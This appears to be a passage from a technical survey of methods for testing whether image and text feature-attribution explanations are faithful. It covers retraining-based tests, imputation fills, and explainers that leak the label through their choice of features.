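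Mask shape can reveal the class even without retraining. Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022), in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, covered the main object in ImageNet photographs with a mask cut exactly to its outline, then tested an ordinary ResNet-50. For sunglasses and obelisks, accuracy fell much less with a black or grey fill than with their own method, which keeps the network from processing the masked region. A pair of sunglasses, for example, is still recognisable when filled in with black. The fill can also cause errors. With a black fill, the model often mistook the prairie grouse for the black grouse.

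Balasubramanian and Feizi separated the effect of shape from that of colour by cutting each mask into four pieces and moving each piece to the opposite corner of the picture. The broken mask has the same colour and area but not the object's outline. It also uncovers parts of the object, so higher accuracy with the broken mask doesn't by itself show that shape is harmless. The comparison is useful for choosing between fills because every fill gets the same pair of masks. A smaller gap between the two accuracies means the model is relying more on the outline.

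### Filling the hole from its neighbours

Rong and colleagues looked for a fill that makes the mask hard to infer from the altered image, which means making I(x′;M) as small as possible. This quantity usually can't be zero, because an image and a mask that both depend on the class will share some information. They also wanted a method fast enough to run on a whole data set, with few settings to tune.

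Noisy linear imputation estimates each missing pixel from the eight pixels around it. The four direct neighbours each get a weight of 1/6 and the four diagonal ones 1/12, so the weights add up to 1. If the direct neighbours all have a brightness of 0.6 and the diagonal ones 0.3, the missing pixel gets 4 × 0.6/6 + 4 × 0.3/12 = 0.5. Where neighbouring pixels are also missing, the method solves all the equations together. It then adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. Without the noise, every filled pixel would exactly equal the weighted average of its neighbours, and a network could learn to detect this pattern.

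The method works because nearby pixels in photographs are usually alike. On CIFAR-10, a pixel's correlation is 0.89 with its direct neighbours and 0.82 with its diagonal neighbours. The network that detects filled pixels made far more errors with this fill than with a constant colour, though it still did better than guessing.

The new fill changed which explainers did well. The researchers ranked all eight explainers twice, once by removing the most important pixels first and once by removing the least important first, the keep-and-retrain order. (Papers often call these orders MoRF and LeRF, for "most relevant first" and "least relevant first".) They compared the rankings using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. The correlation was −0.01 with a constant fill and retraining, and 0.61 with noisy linear imputation.

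With the constant fill, the SmoothGrad version of integrated gradients was the worst of the four methods based on integrated gradients when the tester removed its top pixels, and the best when the tester kept them. An explainer whose masks leak a lot about the class should show this pattern, and the SmoothGrad masks were the ones that let a classifier reach almost 80% accuracy. With the new fill, the SmoothGrad version was the best of the four in both tests.

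Older ROAR results are still somewhat useful. On CIFAR-10, the explainer rankings with the constant fill and with the new one correlated at 0.68 under removal and 0.87 under keep-and-retrain. An explainer that was far ahead with the constant fill will often still be ahead with the new one, but a narrow lead is weak evidence that an explainer is better.

### From a better fill to ROAD

The better fill, noisy linear imputation, also made retraining seem unnecessary. Rong and colleagues compared the rankings from retraining with those from running the original model on the filled images. With a constant fill, the correlation was 0.15 under removal and 0.09 under keep-and-retrain. With noisy linear imputation, it was 0.84 and 0.94. They therefore proposed ROAD (remove and debias), a test that uses noisy linear imputation and skips retraining.

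ROAD is a deletion test that fills the removed region less visibly and measures the original model's accuracy. For one explainer on CIFAR-10, it took 33 seconds, less than 1% of ROAR's time. ROAD also avoids the objection that the evaluator is a different model, because it tests the same model that is being explained.

The fill has a different purpose in ROAD. With retraining, it stops the evaluator model from learning to read the mask. Without retraining, the model never trains on masks at all, so the main danger is distribution shift, which noisy linear imputation reduces but doesn't remove. After Rong and colleagues took out the top half of the pixels according to the SmoothGrad version of integrated gradients, accuracy was as follows:

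| Fill | With retraining | Without retraining | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant colour | 75.0% | 14.7% | 60.3 points |
| Noisy linear | 67.5% | 45.6% | 21.9 points |

At 90% removal, the difference with the new fill was still 36 points, so a fall in ROAD accuracy is a poor measure of how much evidence the tester removed. The argument for ROAD depends on the *order* of the explainers staying about the same.

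### How far the evidence for ROAD goes

That order comes from eight explainers in two closely related families, tested mostly on pictures of 32 by 32 pixels. Rong and colleagues also ran the comparison on Food-101, whose photographs are much larger, and put the results in an appendix. The rank correlations for the two collections were:

| Rankings compared | CIFAR-10, constant fill | CIFAR-10, linear fill | Food-101, constant fill | Food-101, linear fill |
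|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining or not, removing top pixels | 0.15 | 0.84 | 0.12 | 0.81 |
| Retraining or not, keeping top pixels | 0.09 | 0.94 | 0.02 | 0.81 |
| Removing or keeping, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 | −0.26 | 0.26 |
| Removing or keeping, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 | 0.32 | −0.03 |

The Food-101 results support the claim that testers can skip retraining, but not the claim that the two orders give consistent results. In the last row, which is ROAD itself, the new fill made agreement worse. The researchers say that the curves were often very close on this collection, so small differences could change the explainers' ranking. They also note that perfect agreement may not be desirable, since one explainer might be especially good at finding irrelevant pixels. Both points are reasonable, but they weaken the CIFAR-10 result as evidence that ROAD is right.

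Another of their experiments raises doubts about the cause of the improvement. They filled the holes using a generative adversarial network (GAN), a model that generates realistic image content, and found that it hid the mask even better than the linear method. If leakage were the main reason the two orders disagreed, the GAN should have brought them closer than the linear method did, but on CIFAR-10 their correlation was 0.32 with retraining and −0.07 without. The GAN also added features that weren't in the original photograph, such as patterns on a dog's coat, and these may have distorted the scores. Even so, hiding the mask is clearly not enough to make the orders agree.

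The linear fill is also weaker in large holes. An isolated missing pixel has eight real neighbours, but a pixel in the middle of a large hole has none, so its value is a blend of colours from the distant edges. If an explainer selects a whole object, the fill leaves a smooth blob with roughly the object's outline. Rong and colleagues tested how visible their fill was by removing random pixels, which are mostly scattered, so a tester should repeat the check with the masks the explainer actually produces. Song and colleagues report that ROAD also remains sensitive to model-independent processing of the importance map, such as blurring.

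Filling from neighbours can also restore the evidence the tester meant to remove. In *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)*, Park, Seo and colleagues (2024) made an artificial data set with 64 features, all averaging 1 in one class and −1 in the other. They took the correct importance scores, mixed in increasing amounts of noise, and tested the results with ROAR and with a version of ROAD that included retraining. Neither test distinguished good scores from bad ones. This is to be expected with ROAD, because the average of a few neighbours is an excellent guess at any missing value. Even with a constant fill, the class stays obvious until almost every feature is gone, so the failure comes more from duplicated evidence than from the mask.

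Park and colleagues also tested seven explainers on photographs, handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. On the digits and clothing, ROAR and ROAD barely separated the explainers, and random removal beat all of them. Since ROAD's fill should have hidden most of the mask, leakage probably isn't the only reason the explainers did worse than random removal. Duplicated evidence is the more likely explanation in pictures like these, because removing many of a digit's pixels can leave its shape easy to recognize.

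A broader comparison also found weaknesses in ROAD. In *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2024) ranked eight explainers using six convolutional networks and four image collections, in both removal orders. They tested whether an explainer that ranks high in one setting also ranks high in others, and found ROAD's rankings no more consistent than those from simple baselines. They add that the filled-in pixels have values of their own, and nobody can guarantee that these don't affect the prediction.

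### ROAD in 2025 and 2026

Researchers now often use ROAD as a replacement for ROAR that takes less compute. ROAD reduces distribution shifts but does not eliminate them, as the 22-point gap on CIFAR-10 shows. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024) make the same criticism of ROAD in *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, and fault ROAR for changing the model under test. Some papers overstate ROAD's benefits. *Smaller is Better* (2025), a study of AI systems for vehicles, for example, prefers it because it "avoids distribution shifts" and needs no retraining.

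In the original ROAD paper, the correlation between results for the two removal orders was 0.58 on CIFAR-10 and about zero on Food-101. *H-Sets* (2026), which introduces an explainer for combinations of image features, reports ROAD in only one order because it mistakenly says that the original paper found the same results for both. It is safer to run both orders, as *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) does, with removal levels from 10% to 90%.

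*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* uses ROAD on ImageNet as a "leakage-aware" check alongside its ROAR test on CIFAR-10. Its new explainer came first with all three networks. The ROAD result adds some support, but it doesn't rule out leakage in the ROAR result, because the ROAR test used a different data set and filled the removed regions with average values. The paper also describes the ROAD test as using "a fixed imputer", which could mean the same fill for every explainer or a constant colour. Anyone reporting a ROAD score should name the fill, because ROAD with a constant colour is just a deletion test.

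### Other fills, and doing without one

For vision transformers, a tester can avoid choosing a fill by leaving patches out, as Jain and colleagues did. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) show how much this matters in practice. They trained a transformer to sort breast MRI scans into three classes (no lesion, benign and malignant), then ran a deletion test with several fills and with attention masking, which stops the network from using the selected patches in its calculations. The score was the model's average confidence as patches were removed, so lower is better.

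With a black fill far darker than anything in the scans, random deletion scored 0.355 and the explainers between 0.346 and 0.358, so the test barely separated them. With attention masking, random deletion scored 0.512 and the two best explainers 0.336. A constant fill also separated the best explainer from random deletion, at 0.323 against 0.476, when Poolpol and colleagues used the lowest brightness in each scan. They did not try noisy linear imputation, and their model was right on only 57% of the test scans, but their advice to use attention masking for transformers seems sound.

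A more realistic fill can also distort the test, by restoring the evidence that was removed. Balasubramanian and Feizi point out that if a tester removes a dog's snout and uses a generative model to fill the gap, the model will most likely draw a dog's snout. The explainer that correctly identified the snout as evidence then gets no credit.

*Hide&Seek* (2026) describes the theoretical ideal of drawing the missing values from their true distribution given the kept ones. The filled inputs then follow the same distribution as real inputs, so no model can tell them apart. But the proof assumes a fixed set of kept features, and an explainer chooses a new set for each input. Even a perfect fill can't remove the information carried by that choice. Suppose that each input includes two fair coin tosses, unrelated to the class, and that an explainer keeps just one toss, choosing heads if possible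 for class A and tails if possible for class B. The tester replaces everything else with fresh draws. Two heads now come up three times as often in class A as in class B, and the best possible guess of the class is right 62.5% of the time.

Text is harder still, because neighbouring words can't be meaningfully averaged, so noisy linear imputation doesn't apply. The leak occurs there too, and Madsen and colleagues suspect it explains why Recursive ROAR's scores vary more than those of their method based on random masking during training. *F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) applies a similar remedy to images, text and time series. It fine-tunes a copy of the explained model on inputs with random parts missing. The copy learns to handle missing parts but never trains on an explainer's masks, so it can't learn which masks go with which class, and the same copy can evaluate every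 explainer.

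## Explainers that hide the answer in their choice of features

A gradient map can reveal the class by accident, for example when its mask traces a bird's outline. Other explainers are neural networks trained to select features, and their training can reward them for revealing the class. In one common design, the network that selects the features trains alongside the network that scores the selections. A high score may then mean only that the first network has learned to encode the class in its choice of features and the second has learned to decode it.

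### Two networks with one score

Chen, Song and colleagues (2018) introduced L2X, an explainer of this kind, in *Learning to Explain*. Its selector network takes the whole input, gives every feature a weight and selects k features, with k fixed by the user in advance. Its predictor network receives the values of those k features, with zeros everywhere else, and predicts the explained model's output. Training adjusts both networks together to make this prediction as accurate as possible. Explaining a new input then takes a single run of the selector, whereas LIME needs thousands of runs of the explained model.

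L2X is meant to select the features that have the most mutual information with the output. Calculating that quantity requires the probability of each output given any subset of the features. These probabilities are unknown, so L2X uses the predictor's estimates instead. The estimates give a lower bound on the mutual information, and training raises that bound. But the bound is on the information in everything the predictor receives, which includes the positions of the selected features as well as their values. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) notes that the information-theoretic reading of L2X holds only if the predictor's output matches the true probabilities given the selected values. L2X's training does not enforce this match.

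Yoon, Jordon and van der Schaar (2019), in *INVASE*, let the number of selected features vary from one input to the next. Their selector gives each feature its own probability of selection, and training maximizes the average of

log q(y | selected features) − λ × (number of selected features).

Here q is the probability that the predictor assigns to the correct answer y, and λ is the penalty for each selected feature. A third network, which sees the whole input, makes training steadier but doesn't affect which selections score best.

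Both explainers train the predictor on masked inputs, as ROAR does with its evaluator model. In ROAR the explainer stays fixed while the evaluator learns, but here the selector learns too, and its score rises whenever its choices make the answer easier to guess, for whatever reason. The argument for its explanations is therefore circular. The selected features count as important because the predictor can work out the answer from them, but the predictor learned to do that from the selector's choices.

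### A digit from one pixel

In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) trained L2X on MNIST, a collection of 70,000 handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels. With k set to 1, the predictor identified the digit from a single pixel 96.0% of the time, compared with 97.8% for a network that saw all 784 pixels.

The brightness of one pixel can't distinguish ten digits. When Jethani and colleagues gave the same pixels to a network that couldn't have learned a code, it was right 11.4% of the time, which is close to guessing. The selector had already recognized the digit, and the predictor inferred it from the pixel's position.

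They chose k = 1 by trying six values between 1 and 200 and keeping the smallest one whose accuracy stayed within five points of the full network's. Anyone who wanted short explanations without losing much accuracy might do the same, and would end up with the setting at which L2X's explanations are worthless.

One feature is enough to reveal the class whenever there are at least as many features as classes and the input fully determines the class. If the classes and features are numbered and an input belongs to class 7, the selector keeps feature 7 and blanks out the rest. The predictor then finds the only position that isn't blank and outputs its number. Every answer is correct, although the predictor never uses the feature's value. Under the INVASE formula, accuracy cannot rise any further and each additional feature lowers the total by λ, so the best possible selector keeps at most one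 feature per input.

The code also has many more masks available than it needs to identify each class. With 784 pixels, there are 785 ways to keep at most one and 307,721 ways to keep at most two. The explainer can use the extra masks to encode uncertainty, so that keeping one pixel means "certainly a 3" and keeping another means "probably a 3, perhaps an 8". Jethani and colleagues use this to extend the result to tasks in which the input leaves some uncertainty about the class.

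The proof assumes that the predictor can tell a blank from a real value, which is always possible if the fill is a value that no real feature takes. *Hide&Seek* points out that even zero works for continuous measurements, because a real measurement is almost never exactly zero. The proof also describes the best possible score, which training may not reach, but the digit experiment shows that ordinary training can get close.

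### Why retraining doesn't break the code

A keep-and-retrain test replaces the predictor with an evaluator model that took no part in the selector's training. This would remove the code only if the code existed solely in the old predictor's weights.

But the masks themselves encode the digit. The selector uses the same pixel for sevens in the training pictures as in the test pictures, and the new model trains on thousands of masked pictures labeled with the correct digit. It has to learn which pixel positions go with which digits, a much easier task than reading handwriting. Jethani and colleagues raise this objection to ROAR. Retraining protects the test from unfamiliar inputs by letting the new model learn from the explainer's masks, but this also lets the model learn any code the masks contain. Testing on held-out data doesn't help, because the code works just as well on new inputs.

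### A definition of encoding

A mask can legitimately predict the class. If the task is to tell whether an object is on the left or the right, for example, a mask that selects the object also shows which side it is on. A tester therefore needs a definition that distinguishes encoding from legitimate selection, and Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024) give one in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*.

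One of their examples has three features, A, B and C, each of which is 0 or 1 like the toss of a fair coin. If C is 1, the label equals A 90% of the time. If C is 0, it equals B 90% of the time. An explainer looks at C, selects A or B accordingly, and never selects C. Suppose that A is 1:

| What the reader knows | Probability that the label is 1 |
|---|---|
| A is 1 | 70% |
| A is 1, and the explainer selected A | 90% |
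| A is 1, and the explainer selected B | 50% |

The value of A justifies only 70% confidence. The rest comes from the explainer's choice of A, from which the reader can infer that C is 1.

In general, let v be a set of features and x_v their values, and let E_v be 1 if the explainer selects exactly v and 0 otherwise. An explanation is encoding if the label y still depends on E_v after the reader knows x_v. (This must happen for explanations that come up with more than zero probability.) Puli and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to two conditions holding together:

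- P(E_v = 1 | x_v) < 1, so the selected values do not already show that the explainer would select v.
- P(y | x_v, E_v = 1) ≠ P(y | x_v, E_v = 0), so learning that it did select v changes the odds on the label.

An explainer that always selects the same features can't encode, because its choice never varies. An explainer that chooses by a coin toss unrelated to the label can't encode either. In the left-or-right task, an explainer that keeps the half with the object isn't encoding, because a reader who sees the object in that half already knows that the explainer would have kept it, so the first condition fails. When an explanation doesn't encode, predicting from it is the same as predicting from the values it shows. Puli and colleagues call this property "what you see is what you get". The definition also covers explanations of a model, with the model's output as y.

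### By position, by prediction and by omission

The digit code is a case of encoding by position, in which the selected values are irrelevant. Puli and colleagues give a medical example. An explainer has to select the patient characteristics that point to bacterial pneumonia rather than a common cold. It selects the patient's height when pneumonia is likely and hair colour otherwise. A height of 175 cm is not evidence of pneumonia, but anyone who knows the explainer's rule can make the diagnosis by seeing that it selected height.

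Encoding by prediction is harder to notice because the selected feature looks like evidence. For example, in the review "My day was terrible, but the movie was not great," the explainer uses "not great" to predict that the review is negative. It then selects "terrible" because that word on its own suggests a negative review more strongly than "not great" does. But "terrible" describes the reviewer's day, and it predicts the label well only because the explainer would have selected something else if the reviewer had liked the film.

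No one needs training to read this code, so it can pass tests that a position code would fail. Chen and colleagues tested L2X on film reviews by giving the explained model only the ten words that L2X selected. The model reached the same verdict as before on over 90% of the reviews. People who read the ten words agreed with the model 84.4% of the time, slightly more than the 83.3% that an earlier study found for people reading whole reviews. Neither the model nor the people had trained on L2X's masks, so these results can't come from a pure position code, and they show that the words carried sentiment. But a selector would do just as well if it picked the harshest words whenever the model's verdict was negative, whatever those words referred to.

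In encoding by omission, an explainer leaves out a feature that determines which other features matter. Jethani and colleagues describe a model that predicts the risk of death for patients with chest pain. Troponin is a substance in the blood that indicates heart damage. If its level is abnormal, the most useful further evidence is a scan of the heart. If it is normal, the pain may have another cause, and a chest X-ray may be more useful. An explainer can select the scan for some patients and the X-ray for others without selecting troponin. The selected images are relevant, but a doctor reading the explanation would not learn that the prediction also depended on the troponin level.

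Training a selector and a predictor together favours this omission. The predictor can infer the troponin result from the type of image it receives, so selecting troponin too would add a penalty of λ without improving the prediction. Jethani and colleagues prove this for cases in which each branch uses a different set of features. *Hide&Seek* extends the proof to any feature that matters only through the range its value falls in, even when the branches use the same features. In its example, a café's profit depends on one set of drinks in cold weather and another in warm weather. The selector can keep the temperature on cold days and blank it out on warm ones, so that a blank means "warm". This avoids the penalty for one feature on every warm day with no loss of accuracy.

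If half the days are warm, this trick hides the temperature half the time. *Hide&Seek* reports an experiment with 11 features in which the sign of the last one decides which of the others matter. A correct explainer would always select the last feature, but INVASE selected it for about 51% of inputs and L2X for about 58%. INVASE found between 83% and 90% of all the important features. Adding the deciding feature by hand whenever it was missing raised this to more than 99%, so the leak accounts for nearly all of INVASE's misses. On data built from the same formulas, Jethani and colleagues found that L2X selected the deciding feature as rarely as 24% of the time.

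The explainer in *Hide&Seek* also trains its two networks together, but it mixes unselected features with random draws from their usual values, so they don't appear as blanks. It selected the deciding feature for nearly every input, even when the features were strongly correlated. These results are good, but the experiments don't cover every code a selector might learn.

An explanation that omits a feature can defeat both directions of the retraining test. In the example with features A, B and C, if the tester keeps the selected feature, the evaluator model sees which one it is, infers C, and is right 90% of the time, as it would be with the whole input. If the tester removes the selected feature, accuracy falls to 50%, because the remaining features don't help predict the label. Both scores are the best possible, even though the explanation hides C. Training a classifier on the masks alone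 would expose the digit code immediately, but it finds nothing here because the mask reveals C, which is unrelated to the label by itself.

Encoding can also occur without two networks that train together. Puli and colleagues built a small attention-based model that predicts as well as possible, but its highest attention scores fall on A-type and B-type features and never on the feature that selects between them. They also tested the 2024 language model Llama 3 on reviews such as "My day was resplendent and the movie was hollow", followed by either "that is it" or an instruction to swap the two adjectives. They asked the model for the sentiment and all the words it was based on. In more than 70% of cases, Llama 3 selected the adjective that applied to the movie but not the sentence that determined which adjective that was.

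### Explanations that start from the answer

Many popular explainers, including LIME, integrated gradients and methods based on Shapley values, explain one class at a time. Someone chooses a class, such as "wolf", and the explainer shows what raises or lowers its score. *Don't be fooled* (Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath, 2023) calls such methods class-dependent and shows that the choice of class can leak into the explanation.

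The leak is worst when the tester asks for an explanation of the true label. In one example, a patient's full discharge summary, which includes the phrase "denies chest pain", indicates a 55% chance of returning to hospital. If the patient did return, an explainer that selects words supporting the true label may drop "denies" and keep "chest pain", raising the apparent chance to 80%.

Jethani and colleagues prove that a subset of the features can in this way predict the label better than all of them. In their proof, x₁ is a random number between 0 and 1, x₂ is always ½, and the label is 1 with probability (x₁ + x₂)/2. The explainer shows x₁ when its value favours the true label, and otherwise shows only x₂, which is uninformative. If x₁ is 0.2, for example, label 1 has a probability of 35%. When the true label is 0, the reader sees x₁ and assigns that label a probability of 65%, the same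 as with the full input. When the true label is 1, the reader sees only x₂ and assigns it 50% instead of 35%. The reader always gives the true label at least as much probability as the full input would justify, and sometimes more, so one feature scores higher on average than both together.

This reader uses only the values and has learned no code. The leak can therefore still affect an evaluator model trained on random subsets, even though such a model can't learn a selector's private code.

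To test whether explainers leak the label in practice, Jethani and colleagues ran seven class-dependent explainers on heart traces, photographs of the retina and hospital discharge summaries. When the class to explain was the true label, the evaluator model predicted better from many explainers' top-ranked features than from the full input. An imperfect evaluator model could also cause this if it handled small subsets of features better than full inputs. To gauge that effect, they tested two explainers that take all classes into account and provably can't leak the label on average. Predictions from these explainers' top-ranked features were sometimes better than those from the full input too, but by much less, so leakage is probably the main cause.

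Explaining the predicted class is safer. The prediction depends only on the input, so the selected features can't, on average, predict the true label better than the whole input does. In individual cases, the selection can still make the evidence for a prediction look stronger than it is. If a model gives a patient a 52% chance of dying and the explainer highlights only the notes that support that prediction, a doctor in a hurry may miss the notes that suggest the patient will survive.

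Another problem arises when a tester trains the evaluator model on the explained model's predictions, because the explainer is given the same predicted class that the evaluator model has to predict. An explainer that shows only supporting evidence will make that class easy to predict, even for inputs on which the explained model's prediction was nearly a tie. Explaining the same class for every input prevents this, because a fixed choice carries no information about any particular input. Jethani and colleagues consider such explanations useful in their own right, for example to find which parts of molecules stop bacteria from growing, but they say how best to evaluate them is an open question.

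### What to ask about an explainer

Before trusting a score, a tester should find out what information the explainer was given. If it had access to the true label, the tester should run it again without the label, because there is no reliable way to subtract the leak afterwards. Nearly every explainer has access to the whole input, which is enough for a powerful one to classify the input itself and encode the result. Very high accuracy from very few features is therefore suspicious, though access to the whole input isn't a reason to reject an explainer. A simple check is to keep each mask but replace the selected values with values from other inputs. If accuracy hardly changes, the evaluator model was relying on the mask. This check detects position codes but can miss omissions, because the selected value may still matter, as it does in the example with A, B and C.

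The tester should also ask whether anyone trained or tuned the explainer on the score. L2X's training maximizes the accuracy of its own predictor, so that accuracy can't be evidence that the explanations are good. Tuning is a milder form of the same problem. Someone who tries several budgets or smoothing settings and reports the one with the highest keep-and-retrain accuracy favours whichever setting leaks most. Choosing by a score that resists encoding is better, but Jethani and colleagues warn that for explainers like L2X, whose training objective is best met by encoding the answer in the choice of features, this works only to the extent that training has failed to find such an encoding.

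## Scoring selections with a model trained on random subsets

In ROAR and keep-and-retrain, the evaluator model can learn an explainer's code because it trains on the explainer's masks. Jethani and colleagues propose training the evaluator on random masks instead, and using the explainer's masks only for the final scoring. They call this evaluator EVAL-X.

### Training on coin tosses

For each training input, the tester keeps every feature with probability one half and replaces the rest with a mask token, a value that no real feature takes. The evaluator model has to predict the label from what remains. Training maximizes the average of

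log q(y | m(x, r)), where each entry of r is 1 or 0 with probability ½.

Here x is the input, y is its label and r is the random mask. The masked input is m(x, r), and q is the probability that the evaluator model gives to the correct label. Each time an input is used, the tester draws a new r independently of x and y.

This independence keeps the evaluator model from learning the code. L2X could encode digits because it kept one pixel position visible for sevens and another for threes. Under random masks, every position is visible as often for sevens as for threes, so the position of a visible pixel is no evidence about the digit. The evaluator model can improve only by using pixel values. If L2X later keeps a single background pixel, the evaluator model has learned no rule for inferring the digit from that pixel's position.

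With D features there are 2^D equally likely masks, so the objective averages over 2^D prediction problems, one for each subset of features. The mask tokens identify which problem to solve. Jethani and colleagues prove that an evaluator model flexible enough to solve them all would give the true probability of the label given any subset. A single model can therefore score every explainer at every budget, whereas ROAR needs new models for each combination.

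To score an explainer, the tester masks each test input according to the explainer's selection, then records the evaluator model's accuracy or the average log-probability it assigns to the correct label. As with ROAR, the labels should come from the explained model if the explanation is meant to describe that model.

For importance maps, which have no fixed budget, Jethani and colleagues in *Don't be fooled* reveal a growing share of the top-ranked features and take the area under the curve of log-probabilities. They also check that the evaluator model does as well as the original model on complete inputs, which is a sensible first step for any tester. The area can hide differences between budgets, because there may be no single ranking that is best at every budget. For example, one feature may be almost decisive alone, while two others are weak alone but fully decisive together. The best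 single feature is then not part of the best pair.

### Digits and chest X-rays

The paper that introduced EVAL-X also introduced an explainer, REAL-X. Like INVASE, REAL-X has a selector network and a predictor network, and it penalizes each selected feature. But REAL-X trains its predictor only on random masks, so the selector can't influence what the predictor learns. To check that any improvement came from this change, Jethani and colleagues built a control, BASE-X, which uses the same optimization method and penalty as REAL-X but trains the two networks together.

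On the handwritten digits, the explainers' selections gave these accuracies:

| Explainer | With its own predictor | With EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

The contrast between REAL-X and BASE-X is good evidence that joint training causes much of the problem. For ones and sevens, BASE-X selected only a few pixels or none at all, so a nearly blank picture was enough to encode the label. REAL-X selected pixels along the strokes, or in places that distinguish one digit from another. It still lost seven points, even though its predictor is trained in the same way as EVAL-X. Its selector was optimized against one predictor and probably learned some of that predictor's mistakes.

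The INVASE result is harder to interpret. Jethani and colleagues say that INVASE selected much the same pixels for every digit. If the selection never varied, it couldn't encode anything, and a perfect evaluator model would do as well as INVASE's own predictor. So either small variations in the masks encoded information, or EVAL-X predicted poorly from those pixels.

In artificial data where one feature determines which others matter, EVAL-X reversed the ranking of two explainers, INVASE and REAL-X. On the first of three data sets, INVASE's own predictor was right 71.3% of the time and REAL-X's 70.1%, but EVAL-X was right 66.8% of the time with INVASE's selections and 68.6% with REAL-X's. REAL-X selected the determining feature for every input in all three data sets, but it also selected more irrelevant features. On the first data set, these made up 10.7% of its selections, compared with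 1.3% of INVASE's.

Jethani and colleagues also used 5,600 chest X-rays, about half of which showed an enlarged heart. The explainers selected blocks of 16 by 16 pixels. A network given the full images reached 78.0% accuracy, and every explainer's own predictor reached at least 73%. When EVAL-X scored the selections, accuracy was 54.0% for L2X, 52.3% for INVASE and 51.7% for BASE-X, and higher for REAL-X. The test set had only 300 images, so the three low scores can hardly be distinguished from guessing or from one another.

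Two radiologists then ranked the four explainers on 50 of the X-rays by whether the selected parts were enough to diagnose an enlarged heart. The average ranks were 1.08 for REAL-X, 2.29 for BASE-X, 2.85 for INVASE and 3.57 for L2X. This supports REAL-X's selections as medical evidence, but it doesn't show that they are faithful to any model, since the radiologists judged what a doctor would need to see.

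### Selections built from word counts

Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, tried to get a high EVAL-X score with word selections that no one would consider explanations. Their classifier labelled film reviews as positive or negative with 92.5% accuracy. They compared how often each word appeared in the positive and negative training reviews. To "explain" a review, they selected the words in it whose frequencies most favoured the classifier's prediction, which was the only information they used from the classifier.

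With ten words, EVAL-X's accuracy averaged 83.7% over five evaluator models, with a spread of 5.4 points. Jethani and colleagues had written that encoding should show up as a sharp decline in accuracy, which Hsia and colleagues took to mean a drop of more than 10%. That puts the cutoff at about 83%, so the test didn't flag these selections. The average was so close to the cutoff that a tester with only one evaluator model might well have flagged the method. Accuracy was only 61.5% with a single word, but averaged 89.4% with 20 words and 92.4% with 100.

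This is encoding by prediction. Given the review "A dull script, but a wonderful cast", the method selects "dull" if the classifier predicted negative and "wonderful" if it predicted positive, and EVAL-X then predicts the same label from the word's ordinary meaning. Training on random masks does not prevent this, because the selected values really are evidence for the label.

Hsia and colleagues also attacked the evaluator model directly. An attacker who has a copy of it can search each review for one word that makes it output the desired label, and so match the classifier's accuracy exactly. Without a copy, an attacker can train substitutes on the same data. Hsia and colleagues trained four substitutes and chose one word per review by majority vote among them. Given only that word, the real evaluator model was right 84.0% of the time.

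The word-count method is the more serious problem for testing faithfulness. It would give identical explanations, and therefore identical scores, to two classifiers that make the same predictions in entirely different ways. A high EVAL-X score shows that the selected words support the prediction, but not that the classifier used them.

### Weak and strong detection

Puli and colleagues define two ways a test can detect encoding. A test *weakly* detects encoding if no encoding explanation can get the best possible score. It *strongly* detects encoding if every non-encoding explanation scores higher than every encoding one. Weak detection is enough only for someone who can find the best explanation, so someone choosing between two mediocre ones needs strong detection.

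ROAR has neither property, as one counterexample proves. In the data set with features A, B and C, ROAR gives its best possible score to the explainer that hides C, the feature that decides between the other two.

EVAL-X has weak detection if the score is the average log-probability of the label. The proof starts from the best possible score, which comes from selecting the whole input. Any other explanation falls short by the average divergence between the prediction from its selected values and the prediction from the whole input, so it can match the best score only if the two predictions are the same. The explainer computes its choice from the input, so knowing that choice adds nothing to such a prediction, and the explanation therefore doesn't encode.

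This guarantee doesn't extend to accuracy. In simulations by Puli and colleagues, several encoding explanations matched the accuracy of the best possible explanation, because accuracy is the same whether the evaluator model gives the right answer a probability of 70% or 90%. The digit results above and the film-review attack both used accuracy. Log-probability is the safer choice, but Hsia and colleagues didn't report it, so it is unclear how their selections would have scored on it.

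EVAL-X lacks strong detection, as the A, B and C data set also shows. The explainer that hides C scores −0.44, while one that always selects C, and so can't encode, scores only −0.69. Puli and colleagues prove that no explanation limited to one feature can score higher than the one that hides C. Such limits are common because people want short explanations, and searching for the highest EVAL-X score under one can produce an explanation that encodes.

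REAL-X is such a search. When Puli and colleagues restricted it to one feature, its selections matched the encoding pattern on at least 80% of inputs in simulated data. *Hide&Seek* lists REAL-X among the explainers that avoid information leakage, and in its experiments REAL-X always selected the deciding feature, but those experiments didn't fix the number of features it could select. Training the predictor on random masks keeps it from learning a code from the selector, but the selection can still leave out features that determined it.

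### A penalty for what the choice reveals

To obtain strong detection, Puli and colleagues subtract a penalty from the EVAL-X score:

STRIPE-X = EVAL-X − α × ENCODE-METER.

ENCODE-METER is the average of I(E_v; y | x_v), in the notation of the definition of encoding. It is the information that the act of selection adds about the label once the selected values are known. It is zero exactly when the explanation doesn't encode. The tester chooses the weight α.

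The proof of strong detection uses a threshold of −H(y), the score for guessing from the class frequencies alone (−0.69 for two equally common classes). A non-encoding explanation has no penalty and can't score below the threshold, because at worst its values don't help predict the label. An encoding explanation has a positive penalty, so its score falls below the threshold when α is large enough. A STRIPE-X score below −H(y) is therefore a sign of encoding.

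Mutual information is symmetric, so the tester can estimate the penalty by checking whether the label helps to predict the explainer's choice:

1. Train an EVAL-X model.
2. Run the explainer and record which set of features it selects for each input.
3. Train a second model to predict that choice from the values of the selected features, sometimes with the label and sometimes without it.
4. Measure how far the second model's predictions change when it receives the label, using labels drawn from the EVAL-X model, and average the result.

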